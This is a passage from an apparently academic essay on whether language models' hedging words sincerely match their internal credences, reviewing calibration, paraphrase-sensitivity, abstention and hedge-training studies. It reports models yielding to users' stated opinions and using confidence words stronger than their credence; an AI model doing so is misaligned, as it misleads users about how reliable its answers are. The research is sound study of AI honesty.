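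Agreement among repeated answers is also only a proxy for credence, and in this study the hedge itself may distort it, because the judging model sees the whole sentence. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received an estimated credence of 1.00. Perhaps Qwen3-32B was sure of the birthplace and hedged for no reason. But perhaps all 20 of the other answers also expressed doubt, and the judge found them consistent with the hedged sentence. The score would then measure how consistently the model expressed doubt, not how confident it was of the birthplace. If this happened often, the method would overstate the credence behind weak words and understate the difference between weak and strong ones.

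Liu and Cohan also asked the models to hedge and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. A model that must hedge may pick a phrase for variety. In free conversation, it might use these phrases more consistently, or hedge too rarely to have a scale.

### Fitting the words to the right answers

Duan and colleagues used another method to build a table of values for each model's confidence words. They asked models to use such words in their answers, gave them a list of examples, and recorded which answers were right. A program then searched for the word values that best predicted whether an answer was right. If an answer contained several confidence words, the program averaged their values.

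For a word that appears alone in n answers, k of them right, the program looks for the value v that makes this sum as small as possible:

−k·log v − (n − k)·log(1 − v)

The minimum is at v = k/n, the share of answers that were right. If 17 of 25 answers with "almost certain" are right, the best value is 0.68. The program also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases towards each other, so that estimates for rare phrases draw on data from common ones.

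These are some of the values for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the school science questions of SciQ, next to the pooled human readings:

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Duan and colleagues take this as GPT-4o's own scale, and describe 0.68 as the confidence that it expresses with "almost certain". The calculation doesn't support that description, because it compares the model's words with right answers and so measures calibration, without using the model's confidence. The fitted value would be 0.68 if GPT-4o used "almost certain" only at credences of 0.95 or more and was right 68% of the time. It would then be sincere by the public scale but badly overconfident. The value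 would also be 0.68 if GPT-4o used the phrase at a credence of 0.68 and was right 68% of the time. It would then be well calibrated by its own scale but insincere by the public one.

Two cases that Duan and colleagues present as failures of their method come closer to testing sincerity, because they compare a model's words with its repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a wrong diagnosis in a medical exam question and was "fairly confident" that the condition was "most likely" caused by an autoimmune process. In five more attempts at the question, it gave that cause as its final answer only once. People read those two phrases as 76% and 85%, so on this small sample the words were far too strong. In the other case, the model was "not completely confident" about a remedy that it recommended in all five of its other answers. A single private scale would not easily explain why the words were too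 strong in one case and too weak in the other.

### Why "likely" isn't worth zero

A value of 0.00 for "likely" suggests that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word, which is hard to believe. Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions per dataset, and they acknowledge that rare phrases give unstable results. The list of values doesn't show how many answers contained each phrase. If "likely" occurred in only a few answers and most were wrong, the program would push its value towards zero.

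The numbers give another reason for doubt. Eight phrases share the value 0.355, including "because", "can" and "typically", which aren't confidence words. All the values in GPT-4o's list are multiples of 1/31, to three decimal places, and success rates for words that occur with different frequencies are unlikely to share a denominator. The even steps look more like the result of rescaling the list so that the lowest phrase gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If so, the 0.00 for "likely" means only that it came last in the list, and 0.68 and 0.36 aren't plain success rates either.

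Results for other models are no more stable. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008 on medical questions, and "not certain" ranks above "almost certain" on school science. These numbers are too erratic to serve as definitions. The safer conclusion is only that human readings of these words are a poor guide to how often a model's hedged answers are right.

That conclusion gives some support to using the model's own scale. For GPT-4o on school mathematics, the human values gave right answers a higher score than wrong ones only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the fitted values did so about 60% of the time. So a model's words can carry information that the public reading misses. But when Duan and colleagues applied values fitted to one model to the answers of another, the results on SciQ were between 60% and 72%. Much of what the fitted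 values capture therefore seems to be common to several models, not specific to any one model's own scale.

### What is left of the own-scale defence

These studies don't rule out the defence that each model has a fixed but low threshold for every word. But if the threshold is just the lowest credence at which the model has ever used that word, every answer it has given passes, and the test can't distinguish sincere answers from insincere ones. The scale has to come from something other than the answer being judged.

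A model's own scale could come from its past usage, but for most of the models that Liu and Cohan tested, past usage gives different values for different kinds of question and barely puts the hedges in order of strength. The scale could also come from the numbers a model gives when asked what the words mean. Those numbers are fairly close to the public's, so a defence based on them would still hold the model to roughly the public scale. No study has compared all three in the same model, so a newer model might turn out to have a steady private scale, though the evidence so far gives no reason to expect one.

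The defence works best when one model answers one kind of question for the same people. A hospital could work out what probability "likely" corresponds to in its own system and publish the value for its staff. The scale would then be public in the same sense as ICD 203, because the staff would share it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead starts from how listeners understand the words. It assigns values to hedges using a model's ratings, guided by human ratings. The rated sentences contain claims that nobody can check, which keeps the model's own opinion of the claims from affecting the values.

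A model can be held to the public scale even though readers differ on what each word means. In a survey that Liu and Cohan use, the middle half of readers' answers ranged from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 90% to 98% for "almost certain". If a model has credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930, "it likely did" fits the first range. If it says "it almost certainly did", about three quarters of its readers will overestimate its credence by at least 0.18, and following a private rule that they have never seen doesn't make the answer sincere.

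## Whether a model has one credence when wording changes its confidence

The verdicts on the bridge assume that the model asserts something and has a credence of 0.72 in it. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if both are right, the model's credence may depend on how the user words the question, in which case there are several credences to compare with "likely" instead of one.

### Whether models assert anything

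If a model can't assert, its saying "it did" may be neither sincere nor insincere, just as a clock that shows the wrong time isn't lying. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) lists several authors who think chatbots do assert. The obvious objection comes from Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs, and a program may never decide or believe anything.

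Defenders can accept this and call the model's statements "quasi-assertions", which pass on information as assertions do. Freiman and Miller compare an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement by a computer. Passengers learn the same thing from both, for the same reason, so whether to call the computer's announcement an assertion seems to be a question of terminology.

Almotahari answers that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker considers her listener's goal when deciding what to say. This is a form of respect, and it has to be returned, so if models showed it, we would owe them respect too. Almotahari thinks we don't, and concludes that models aren't cooperative speakers and can't make assertions or anything close to them. The argument fails if we do owe models such respect.

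Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people she deals with must be able to sanction her, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model with further training for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction such a model. Users can stop trusting it, so the argument depends on their reason for not counting that as a sanction.

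Neither argument makes the test of sincerity pointless. A system that nobody can sanction might have a credence of 0.72 and use a phrase that requires 0.95. A user who relies on the phrase will then overestimate the system's confidence, whether or not we call the fault insincerity. The test can therefore apply to quasi-assertions, if the system has a credence to compare with its words.

Sometimes the credence that matters is a person's. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which people make through an AI system. When an estate agent sends a buyer a model's sentence "the roof is almost certainly sound" under her own name, she is sincere only if she is that confident herself.

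### Whether there is a credence to match

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street defend three claims, one of which is that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident usually mean it literally. The phrase can't be shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also attribute confidence in claims about the world. Nor can it just mean that researchers have extracted a useful number, because many of them say they want honest models and worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own for the number to reflect.

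Keeling and Street are more cautious about whether such credences exist, which they consider plausible but unproven. A credence in this sense is an internal state that helps to explain what the model does, as a person's confidence helps to explain her behaviour. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street accept this as some evidence for credences, but desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. Experiments on whether models act on an internal measure of confidence address the question more directly.

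The remaining claim is that the usual estimates could be wrong even if models have credences. One possible source of error is temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less predictable. Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no" about the bridge, and "yes" has probability 0.72 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it says "yes" about 87% of the time, and at temperature 2 about 62%. An estimate from repeated answers would change with the setting, even though the model hadn't. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and drawing answers from the model's full range of probabilities. This removes the distortion, but it doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should equal a credence.

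A model can give different probabilities to "yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. A rule that takes the model's credence from only one of the questions arbitrarily favours that wording.

### A credence made from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", to get A. The probabilities of the answers that disagree add up to D. Then

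**credence in p = A / (A + D)**

If the answers that agree have a total probability of 0.54 and those that disagree 0.21, the credence is 0.54/0.75, or 0.72. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of replies that do neither, such as refusals to discuss the subject.

Keeling and Street reject a formula of this kind because some of the remaining probability may fall on "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim. If "yes" has probability 0.18, "no" 0.07 and "probably" 0.70, the formula still gives 0.72, but it uses only a quarter of the probability and ignores "probably", the model's most likely answer.

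Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason to leave confidence words out when they measure a model's credence. They want to ask whether the model's words fit its credence, and that comparison would be partly circular if the words had helped to determine the credence. They hold that a speaker should say "I am certain" only when her credence is very high, and that a mismatch arguably breaks a norm of coherence. This is close to the test c(p) ≥ t(w). But a credence measured without hedges is not very informative about a model that nearly always hedges.

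The formula also can't detect consistent lying. It assigns a high credence to any claim that the model readily affirms, even if the model has learned to say "yes" to things it disbelieves. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and describe what they measure as revealed belief. The formula can show that "almost certainly" is too strong for a model that wavers between "yes" and "no", but not that both answers are insincere.

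### Which models ought to be coherent

Someone who believes that the bridge opened before 1930 shouldn't also believe that it didn't. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether this norm applies to models, and they start from what belief is for. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant is not. A model that has only learned to predict text has a different standard of success, since it succeeds by reproducing any contradictions in its training text. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and is under no obligation to be coherent.

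Further training can change this. If people rate a model's answers and reward the true ones, its internal states can acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then be beliefs, subject to the same coherence norms as ours. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they think is true, which weakens the link to truth itself.

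One norm is that the credences in a claim and in its negation should add up to 1. In the philosopher James Joyce's argument for it, inaccuracy is the squared distance between each credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a model has credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930 and 0.40 that it didn't. Its total inaccuracy is 0.28² + 0.40², or about 0.238, if the bridge did open before 1930, and 0.72² + 0.60², or about 0.878, if it didn't. With credences of 0.66 and 0.34, which add up to 1, the totals would be about 0.231 and 0.871. The second pair is less inaccurate in both cases, so a model that aims at the truth has reason to prefer it.

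Most models learn first from text that contains contradictions and later from ratings for truthfulness. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational, or it may be reproducing contradictions in the text, as the first stage trained it to do. Hofweber and colleagues think that only experiments with controlled training data can separate the two. In related work they trained a new model on such data, and its probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the data were.

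They count a mismatch between a claim and its negation against a model's rationality, not against its having credences. The same reasoning doesn't cover a model whose credence is 0.64 under one wording and 0.80 under another. A claim and its negation are two claims, so a model can have a credence in each even if the two fit together badly. But two wordings of one question concern a single claim, and a credence is supposed to be one number for each claim. If the formula gives two numbers, it hasn't yet determined the credence. Its defenders have to choose a privileged wording, combine the numbers, or accept that a model's credence is relative to the occasion on which someone asks.

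### How often rewording changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. A model rewrote each question several times, and automatic checks removed rewrites that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing. The 13 models answered without random sampling, so a change of answer came from the wording.

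Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results on many single questions changed. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result (right, wrong or no attempt) across wordings. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common one, and 29.7% of the questions had at least two different results. On school mathematics, these two figures were only 3.1% and 15.1%. In the worst cases across all the models, they reached about 23% and 47%. Larger Qwen 3 models were steadier on average, as were models that reasoned at length before answering.

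These figures show that wording matters, but not how far it moves a credence. A model that always gives its most probable answer will switch from "yes" to "no" if its credence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, but not if it falls from 0.98 to 0.60. This kind of study would detect the smaller change but miss the larger one, which matters far more for "almost certainly".

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate confident wrong answers that an equivalent prompt can correct from those that no tested prompt corrects. They name the correctable kind after an illusion in human memory: when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", though they know the ark was Noah's. A model that gets a date right under one wording and wrong under another likewise seems to have the information without always using it.

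Kim and colleagues classified the errors using up to 30 paraphrases of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set, so ten is a reasonable number for testing whether an error depends on wording, though it may not be enough to estimate an average credence.

### Evidence that rewording often does little

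A model's word probabilities can change more than its confidence does. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model assessing a patient. Under one prompt, it gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under an equivalent prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases call for urgent action, and their combined probability is 0.60 each time. An estimate of credence based on only one phrase would change a lot between the prompts, even though the model's credence had stayed the same.

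Dixon grouped phrases by meaning and tested how stable such estimates are. He gave two small OpenAI models evidence from simulated cases whose correct probabilities he could calculate exactly, and used some of the cases to fit a correction that maps the models' phrase probabilities to the correct ones. He then reworded 24 cases and ran each one twice. After rewording, the corrected estimate stayed within a margin he had set in advance 93.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. When he put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, the rates fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. The information was the same, so a model's confidence can depend on the order of the material even when ordinary rewording hardly affects it.

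The estimates were stable even though the models responded to what they read. When Dixon removed evidence, the estimates became much less accurate, and when he added contradictory evidence, they moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. An irrelevant sentence made little difference on average. The sample was small, and his correction may have smoothed out some movement in the models' raw probabilities. But together with the small average shifts that Meyer and colleagues found in stated numbers, the results suggest that an ordinary paraphrase often moves an estimate only modestly.

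Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence before an unchanged question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They tested 16 models on six sets of questions and ten more models on one set. Stable answers were more often right, and newer models were more stable on the one set where all 26 were compared. The paper describes a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of one coherent view.

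If that is right, one might expect an average over wordings to be more informative than any single wording. Their results support this only in part. They scored each method as Meyer and colleagues did, by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. On school arithmetic, stability under neutral sentences scored 0.917, agreement among repeated answers to one wording 0.861, and agreement across paraphrases 0.841. On SimpleQA the scores were 0.823, 0.792 and 0.773. Agreement across paraphrases scored lower than agreement among repeated answers on all six sets, perhaps because some paraphrases changed the meaning. Asking in more ways therefore doesn't always give a better guide to the truth, and none of these scores directly measures how close a method comes to the model's credence.

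### When the user takes a side

Users often reveal what they think when they ask a question. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) presented each of 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset in three ways. The user claimed to know it was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or admitted not knowing. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to agree or disagree and give their confidence as a number.

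Most models tended to agree with the user. Compared with the neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35% when the user endorsed the statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user rejected it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. The gap in calibration error between the best and worst framings was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for o3-mini. Agreement alone can produce much of such a gap. Every statement was true, so a model that always agreed with the user at 90% confidence would have an error of 10 points when the user was right and 90 when the user was wrong.

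Unlike a paraphrase, "I know that this is incorrect" is testimony, and a reasonable listener may become less confident when she hears it. But the user gave no reasons, so large swings are hard to defend. Most of the models had been less confident in the verdicts they gave up under pressure than in those they kept. For o3-mini, average confidence in the neutral version had been about 89% when it kept its verdict and about 71% when it switched. This fits the idea that the model has a credence that the user can change. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, with averages of 71% when it kept its verdict and 76% when it switched.

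A model that gives way to a user is sincere if its credence has changed to match its new answer. If the user's remark lowers its credence from 0.72 to 0.40, for example, "it probably didn't" is a sincere answer, however weak the reason for the change. The same answer is insincere if the credence stays at 0.72 and the model goes along to please the user. Lee and Chowdhary asked for the confidence number in the same reply as the verdict, so the number may have shifted to suit the answer, and their results don't show which case occurred. The seven models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may give way less often.

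### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose a user asks about a better-documented bridge, and the model's credence that it opened before 1930 depends on which of ten equivalent wordings she chooses:

0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.90

The average is 0.958. Suppose "almost certainly" requires 0.95, as in ICD 203, and "likely" requires 0.66, as on the IPCC's scale, with no upper limit on either. We could judge the model's word by its credence on the occasion, its average credence over the ten wordings, or its lowest.

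| Rule | Credence that counts | "It almost certainly did" | "It likely did" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | the one for the wording used | sincere for seven wordings, insincere for three | sincere for all ten |
| Average | 0.958 | sincere for all ten | sincere for all ten |
| Lowest | 0.90 | insincere for all ten | sincere for all ten |

The rules give different answers only when a threshold falls inside the range of the credences. On Kent's scale, "almost certain" starts at 0.87, so all three rules would allow the phrase for every wording.

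Two models with these credences could choose their words differently. One uses "almost certainly" for the seven higher credences and "very likely" for the three lower ones. By the occasion rule it is sincere every time, but two users who ask the same question may get different confidence words. If they compare answers, they may suppose that the model learned something between the two conversations. The other model uses "almost certainly" for every wording. It is consistent, but for three wordings it overstates its credence, by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

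A model can be both sincere and consistent if it picks a word weak enough for every wording. On the IPCC's scale "very likely" starts at 0.90, so the model could sincerely use it all ten times, though it would understate its confidence when that was 0.99. This doesn't work on a scale whose phrases have upper limits. Under ICD 203, "very likely" stops at 0.95, so it is too weak for seven of the ten wordings, and "almost certainly" is too strong for the other three. A model that follows that scale exactly must therefore either change its phrase between wordings or misstate its confidence.

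### Choosing between the three rules

The occasion rule fits best with what sincerity means, because it depends only on the speaker's state of mind as she speaks. If "almost certainly" requires 95% confidence, a woman who was 99% sure yesterday but is 90% sure today overstates her confidence by saying it now, even if her average over the week is above 95%.

The rule is too easy to satisfy. If a model's credence that the bridge opened before 1930 were 0.99 under one wording and 0.30 under another, it could tell one user that the bridge almost certainly opened before 1930 and tell the next that it probably didn't, and be sincere both times. The model's fault is that it has no settled view, which a test of sincerity isn't designed to detect.

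The average rule would give a single verdict on each claim, and it suits the picture of a model as a mixture of views. But the average depends on which wordings are included, and nobody has a complete list. Adding an eleventh wording with credence 0.80 lowers the average to 0.944, and "almost certainly" then fails for everyone. Weighting the wordings by how often people use them also changes the result. If half of all users chose the wording with 0.90 and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine, the average would be about 0.932. Keeling and Street consider pooling answers over equivalent wordings and object that we would need an independent reason to think the result tracks a credence.

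The lowest rule protects users best, because the model's confidence word is then not too strong under any wording. But adding wordings to the list can lower the minimum and never raise it. A long enough search might find an awkward equivalent question that lowers the credence to 0.5, and then even "likely" would fail. Under this rule, a model would also count as insincere at credence 0.99 because of a question that nobody had asked. The rule is too harsh as an account of sincerity, but it makes sense as a cautious policy for a developer who chooses how a model should speak to strangers and can't predict how they will phrase their questions.

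### Whether there is anything for the word to match

A critic may reply that the occasion rule saves the test but no longer tests credence. If the number changes when only the wording does, it looks more like a reaction to the wording than confidence in the claim. A "likely" that matches the number would then reflect the phrasing rather than the model's opinion about the bridge. On this objection, if a model has no credence that persists through rewording, there is nothing for its confidence words to express sincerely.

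The usual answer is that human confidence shifts too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people say "two", though they would say Noah if asked who took them. Nobody infers that they have no beliefs about the ark. Gao and Clarke, in different ways, let a person's credence depend on what is at stake or on which possibilities she takes seriously. Keeling and Street themselves think it plausible that a person with a given credence will report figures near it, and that no single report is a reliable guide. If people can have credences despite such variation, the variation can't by itself show that models have none.

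This answer is good but incomplete, because people can usually correct the mistake. Someone who hears the question about Moses again, with a hint to listen carefully, will withdraw her answer, and her treating it as a mistake is evidence that she had a settled opinion all along. The comparable test for a model is to let it consider several wordings together. Faghih and colleagues came close to this by having models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it. On a sample from SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more right answers, though the gains were small, and the seventh, GPT-4o, gave fewer. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% right to 41.8%, with about half its answers wrong both times. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 28.7, because it declined to answer much less often.

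These results don't show whether a model corrects itself as a person does when she sees that two questions are the same. They compare right answers with wrong ones, not a model's credences before and after it notices the equivalence. A researcher could test this directly by showing a model its conflicting answers, pointing out that the questions are equivalent, and checking whether it settles on one credence and keeps to it in later conversations.

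The size of the shift also matters. In the example of the ten wordings, the credences lie within 0.09 of each other, so it is reasonable to say that the model's credence is around 0.95 and has no exact value, just as a person who is "about 95% sure" would struggle to choose between 94% and 96%. This rough credence is enough for "very likely" if the threshold is 0.90, but too rough to settle whether the model meets a threshold of 0.95. If the credences ran from 0.30 to 0.99, the model would not have even a rough single credence, and the objection would succeed. The same model may therefore have a credence about some claims and not others, such as a steady one about a famous date but none about an obscure date when its answer changes with the wording.

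The model with credence 0.72 about its bridge is an intermediate case. Rewording the question moves its credence to 0.64 or 0.80, but both are above 0.5, so it does have a rough opinion that the bridge opened before 1930. Its credence is not quite stable enough for the IPCC's "likely", because 0.64 falls below that threshold, but it could sincerely say "more likely than not" whichever wording the user chose.

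## Whether a model can be made to keep to fixed thresholds

A model with a fairly stable credence could still choose its words without regard to it. To keep to a scale, it has to take its confidence into account when choosing words and switch phrases at the right thresholds. Researchers have studied both abilities, though often by looking at whether a model chooses to answer at all, which is a simpler decision than choosing a word.

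### When models decline to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied this decision in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They mainly tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers took 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four possible answers. In the first phase, a model had to pick one. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave to that answer, rescaled using 1,000 other questions to match how often the model was right. GPT-4o picked the right answer 63.7% of the time.

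In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The instructions advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o now answered only 43.4% of the questions, and 69.1% of those answers were right.

Nobody had told the models how confident they needed to be, so the researchers worked out an implicit threshold from what they did. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's choices, which can be written as

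**probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − t)/s))**

Here c is the model's confidence, t is the confidence at which it declines half the time, and s measures how gradually it goes from declining to answering. If s were close to zero, the model would decline every question below t and answer every question above it. When its confidence is s above t, the model still declines 27% of the time.

| Model | Share of questions declined | Implicit threshold (t) | Gradualness (s) |
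|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The thresholds differ widely even though the instructions were the same, and none of them is sharp. DeepSeek usually answers when its confidence is above 0.74, but according to the curve it still declines about 27% of the time at 0.92 and answers about 27% of the time at 0.56. A speaker who used "likely" this loosely would often say it when her confidence was well below her own threshold.

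The figure for GPT-4o is the least certain. Kumaran and colleagues also published a fit that uses confidence alone, whose coefficients give a halfway point of about 0.56. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined so rarely (4% of the time) that they left it out of the analysis.

For GPT-4o, confidence still predicted the choice much better than the other factors tested, such as the question's difficulty, subject and structure, and how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. So a model that declines when it is unsure is not just reacting to the kind of question. But confidence explained only a modest part of the variation, so a model's credence alone doesn't determine what it will do.

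### Changing the confidence inside a model

Low confidence might accompany the decision to decline without causing it. In the third phase, the researchers tested this on Gemma, whose internal activity they could edit. They averaged its activity over 25 questions on which it was highly confident, did the same for 25 on which it wasn't, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the difference to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

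Gemma declined about 28% of these questions without any intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in how Gemma acted at a given level of confidence accounted for about a quarter. The extra confidence wasn't justified, since Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

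This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that this is credence in the answer. The researchers ranked the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the difference they added may partly represent willingness to answer. A person can become more willing to speak without becoming more confident in what she says.

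### Telling a model where to draw the line

The last phase comes closest to a fixed threshold. The researchers told each model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to ask for outside advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction perfectly would answer whenever T was below 80 and ask for advice whenever it was above. The researchers estimate that, at 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or ask for advice when T was 46, Gemma when it was 54, Qwen when it was 67 and DeepSeek when it was 76. All four models asked for advice more often as T rose, but all except DeepSeek were considerably more cautious than the instruction required.

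DeepSeek seems to keep fairly closely to the thresholds, but that result depends on how hard the questions are. The researchers' equation includes an adjustment for difficulty, which their figures at 80% confidence appear to leave out, as if every question were among the hardest. With the adjustment for a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's halfway point is about 97, so it would often answer when it should have asked for advice. Its boundary was also the most gradual of the four. According to the fitted curve, even on the hardest questions, at 80% confidence and with T set to 60, it would ask for advice about 40% of the time.

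The wording of the instruction also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which asked for advice less than 5% of the time until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one under which Gemma always asked for advice when T was 100. So a user can't assume that a model will keep to a threshold it is given, because the instruction may fail where a paraphrase of it would work.

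### Why declining is not choosing a word

Deciding whether to answer takes only one threshold, but a scale of confidence words takes several, and a model could keep to the first without keeping to the others. A model that answered only when its confidence was above 0.75 might still say "almost certainly" at 0.76. The experiments also required a single digit as the answer, so the model could not hedge or reason beforehand.

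In a separate step, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, with the ranges printed beside them. "Likely" stood for 0.6 to 0.7 and "almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. The chosen phrases still correlated only moderately with the confidence measured from the models' probabilities (0.32 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They were also worse than that measured confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

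The phrases helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers had taken the probabilities into account, so the models didn't necessarily choose their words badly. In Gemma, the researchers could predict both the phrases and the probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it answered. Kumaran and colleagues infer that each measure captures part of a richer internal state. If that is right, a mismatch between a word and one estimate of credence doesn't prove that the word was insincere, and a sound test needs at least two estimates.

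### Training a model to use a table of words

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose the right hedge directly. They start from this table, which draws on the human readings that Vogel and colleagues collected:

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible |
| above 0.10, to 0.20 | almost impossible |
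| above 0.20, to 0.30 | unlikely |
| above 0.30, to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| above 0.40, to 0.55 | possible |
| above 0.55, to 0.70 | likely |
| above 0.70, to 0.80 | quite likely |
| above 0.80, to 0.90 | very likely |
| above 0.90, to 1 | certain |

The training data come from the model itself, in five steps.

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program finds the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, and this share counts as the model's confidence in the answer.
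3. The program looks up the hedge for that confidence in the table.
4. Another model works the hedge into the sentence, or the program adds a short sentence such as "It is quite likely" at the end.
5. The researchers train the model on the hedged answers.

The training never tells the model which answers are right, so it should teach the model to report its confidence without changing what it believes. This makes it a method for sincerity rather than calibration. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will remain confident in it and will describe it as "certain".

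Eikema and colleagues trained three fairly small models on more than 5,000 questions about obscure people and works. They then scored how closely the strength of each answer's wording matched the model's confidence, as estimated from 20 further answers. The score gives equal weight to each tenth of the confidence scale. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. These are the scores when the researchers worked the hedges into the sentences:

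| Model | Before training, usual prompt | Before training, told to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The gain carried over to two sets of questions the largest model hadn't trained on. It scored 0.76 and 0.77 on them, and its share of correct answers fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Its choice of hedges also didn't depend on this particular table, since it scored 0.80 when the researchers replaced the nine phrases with others, such as "good chance" and "highly probable".

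A score of 0.78 is much better than 0.52, but it still means that the strength of the words differed from the estimated confidence by 0.22 on average, almost the width of the "likely" range in ICD 203. The average also treats understatement and overstatement alike, so it doesn't show how often a word was too strong. Among 932 answers from the largest model, 94 matched its confidence less well than its answers before training did. "Very likely" appeared in 7.5% of all the answers and in about 27% of those 94.

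A model that followed this table perfectly would still depart from the published scales. Under the table, a model with credence 0.92 should say that its answer is "certain", while under ICD 203 even "almost certain" requires at least 0.95. With credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930, the model should say "quite likely", because "likely" stops at 0.70 in the table. At the low end, about a third of the largest model's answers contained the word "impossible". Asked who directed a film, it might name someone and add that it was impossible that this person did. A speaker with low credence in their best guess should say "I don't know", or perhaps "my guess is", but the table includes neither phrase.

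### Asking a model to attend to its own uncertainty

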